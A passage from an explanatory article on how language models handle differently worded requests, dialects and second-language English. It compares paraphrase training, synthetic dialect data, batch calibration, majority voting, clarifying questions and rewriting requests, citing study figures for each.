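| Right under at least one | 42.0% | 36.0% | 26.5% | 24.5% |

The share of questions the model answered correctly in every wording tripled on SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions that also supplied the training data. It also rose on PopQA, which wasn't used for training. But the share the model answered correctly in at least one wording fell. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, but others may be facts that users could previously get by rephrasing the question.

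The researchers did not report results for a version trained on the original questions alone, so it is unclear how much the difficult paraphrases contributed. Newer models still need a method like this. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to at least one of five paraphrases for 26% of the SimpleQuestions items it had first answered correctly, though some of these changes may be random.

### Training data for dialects

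All these methods need suitable wordings to train on. For a dialect with few written sources, one shortcut is to have a model produce more data. Li and de Wynter (2026) tested this in *The Hrunting of AI* with African American English, three dialects of England (Yorkshire, Geordie and Cornish English) and West Frisian, a language closely related to English. People rewrote 1,000 ordinary prompts in each, and four models wrote replies in the same variety. Three native speakers judged whether each reply was in the right variety, correct and complete.

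The table gives the annotators' agreement by Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect, and the share of replies they accepted from two of the models.

| Variety | Agreement | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 0.98 | 96.4% | 95.2% |
| Yorkshire English | 0.96 | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| Geordie | 0.67 | 71.0% | 64.4% |
| West Frisian | 0.61 | 39.0% | 38.6% |
| Cornish English | 0.51 | 58.3% | 55.1% |

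A developer could probably use the models' Yorkshire English replies as training data after a light check, but for Cornish English the models often wrote in Cornish, a Celtic language, or borrowed Scottish words.

A few speakers can't read millions of replies to filter out the bad ones, so Li and de Wynter trained Qwen3 8B to predict the speakers' verdicts. Training on human verdicts raised its accuracy on Cornish English from 55.2% to 70.0%. Adding prompts and verdicts from a model instead lowered accuracy by 9.4 points. Preference training, which shows a model pairs of outputs and pushes it towards the better one, lowered accuracy by 17.3 points, though they tried it only on Cornish English.

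They argue that speakers of a small, unstandardised dialect disagree about what counts as correct, so a model can't learn a clear standard from their judgements. That may explain the Cornish result, but synthetic data can still help when annotators disagree. The West Frisian annotators agreed only slightly more often than the Cornish ones, yet synthetic data improved the judge for West Frisian, as it did for Yorkshire English.

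The judge's high scores may also be misleading. After training on human verdicts, it scored 96.0% on Yorkshire English and 91.6% on African American English, with F1 scores, which penalize both wrong approvals and missed ones, of 98.0 and 95.6. A judge that approved every reply would get exactly these scores if 96.0% and 91.6% of the replies were good. The judge may therefore have learned only that bad replies are rare, which would make it useless as a filter.

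Unlike most work on training, the study used real speakers. But it trained a model to judge dialect writing, not to carry out requests in dialect. Evidence on training for spoken requests is even more limited. When Hu and colleagues tried light training on imitation speech, it recovered almost none of the lost accuracy.

### Calibration

Some wordings make a model favour one answer whatever the question. Batch calibration, which Seleznyov and colleagues included in their comparison, corrects for this without any training. It scores each possible answer y to an item x as

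score(y) = log P(y | x) − average over the batch of log P(y | xᵢ),

where the batch is a collection of items with the same instruction. Subtracting logarithms amounts to dividing by the answer's typical probability. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% for one email, but typically gives it 70%. The ratio is 0.86. For "no" it is 40/30, or 1.33, so the calibrated answer is "no".

Calibration raised average accuracy for all eight open models and significantly reduced the spread for six, with almost no extra computation. But it assumes that the possible answers are about equally common. When the researchers changed each task so that 90% of its items had the same correct answer, calibration's performance dropped more than any other method's, because it treated the real imbalance as a bias.

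Calibration also requires the model's probabilities, which some commercial services hide, and a batch of items with the same few possible answers. A company that sorts thousands of complaints into categories has such a batch, unlike the tenant with one letter. The comparison tested only changes in layout. If complaints in Indian English are more often about billing, for example, calibrating them as a separate batch could push correct "billing" labels towards other categories.

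### Asking several ways and voting

A system can also ask the model the same question in several wordings and combine the answers. Averaging the probabilities significantly reduced the spread for four of the eight open models, but it also reduced accuracy, because one bad layout could lower the average. A majority vote is less vulnerable to a single bad wording and works without access to probabilities. Seleznyov and colleagues tried majority voting on ten tasks with two larger models.

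| Model | Accuracy, single layout | Accuracy, vote | Spread, single layout | Spread, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 62.5% | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 74.2% | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |

The vote made results steadier without making them more accurate. This can happen because voting raises accuracy on questions the model usually gets right and lowers it on questions it usually gets wrong, so the gains and losses can cancel out. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question put to it in five wordings, and its errors are independent. If it has a 70% chance of being right under each wording, the majority answer is right 84% of the time. If the chance is only 40%, the majority answer is right 32% of the time. Voting also can't correct an error the model makes under every wording.

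Running five wordings also costs five times as much as running one, or more if another model has to write them. If that model misreads the request, the mistake affects every vote. Given the tenant's transcript, it might write five fluent requests for a two-sentence summary, and the vote would be unanimous but wrong. Summaries are also harder to vote on because no two are identical, so a program can't simply count matching answers.

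When the possible answers are known, a developer can have the program pick the one to which the model gives the highest probability, instead of having the model write an answer. Seleznyov and colleagues found that this reduced the variation across layouts for all eight open models. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation fell from about 16 points to 1.5. Hua and colleagues found the reverse, but they used an LLM to judge the written answers. Seleznyov and colleagues required an exact match, so many of their unstable answers may have been correct but in the wrong form.

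### Asking the user

If a request has two plausible readings, the surest remedy is to ask which one the user meant. Neither Sadrieh nor Seleznyov and colleagues tested this, so the case for it rests on reasoning. A question is worthwhile when

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the model's first reading is wrong, L is the cost of acting on a wrong reading, and c is the cost of interrupting the user. The tenant can easily ask again if a summary has two sentences instead of three, so a question is hardly worth the trouble. An assistant that is about to delete emails on the strength of a hint should ask even if it is fairly sure.

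Asking clarifying questions fails when the model doesn't notice the ambiguity. A model that mistakes a polite request for a remark won't ask whether it was a request. A model can also ask too often. If it has more trouble interpreting second-language English, people who write it will get more questions, even about requests that another person would understand at once. A company can check for this by counting clarifying questions separately for each group of users.

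Unlike the other methods here, asking for clarification can recover details the request left out, such as which customer's record to change.

### Rewriting the request into standard English

A system can also translate each request into standard written English before the main model sees it. This requires one extra model call, which a small model can handle. It works only if the rewrite keeps every detail. In HIVE's tests of imitation dictation, tidying the text recovered little accuracy, and compressing it lost much more.

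Rewriting can also remove things the writer wanted to keep. For *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026), Navneet, Chandra and Zhang collected 1,490 emails, social media posts and news texts in Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian and American English. Five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters rewrote each text under three instructions, which gave 22,350 paraphrases. The researchers then counted how many of 108 typical expressions had disappeared.

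When asked to make the text more professional and grammatically correct, the models removed 53% of these expressions. They removed 71.5% of the markers of politeness and social relations, such as "Respected Sir" or the Singaporean "lah", 56.3% of the grammatical features, such as "discuss about", and 37.1% of the regional vocabulary.

The researchers' headline figure is much lower, at 10.26%. They say they left out texts with no such expressions, but their sample sizes cover all 1,490 texts, including the American ones. The American texts had no such expressions to remove, so including them probably pulled the average down. The 53% figure is the better estimate of how often an expression is lost when a text contains one.

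Instructing the models to preserve the writer's cultural voice reduced the average loss by 29%. Sometimes the model kept a word but not its function. For example, a "kindly" that had shown respect for a superior became ordinary politeness. A program that forced the models to copy the marked expressions did better, reducing the loss by 47% on a sample of 200 texts, but it can protect only the expressions on its list.

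These texts came from real writers, but the study did not measure whether a model does a task better after rewriting. It checked whether meaning was preserved by comparing numerical descriptions of the original and the rewrite, a method that may rate "in two sentences" and "in three sentences" as nearly identical. If only the model will read a request, the rewrite can drop "kindly" without harm, but not the number of sentences.

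The system can damage a person's voice when it rewrites text that someone else will read. If the tenant drafts a reply to the landlord in Indian English and asks for a spelling check, a system that standardises the whole message first will give the model a different letter from the one the tenant wrote. A safer design rewrites only the instruction and passes along the original request with the new version, so that the model still receives "two no sorry three".
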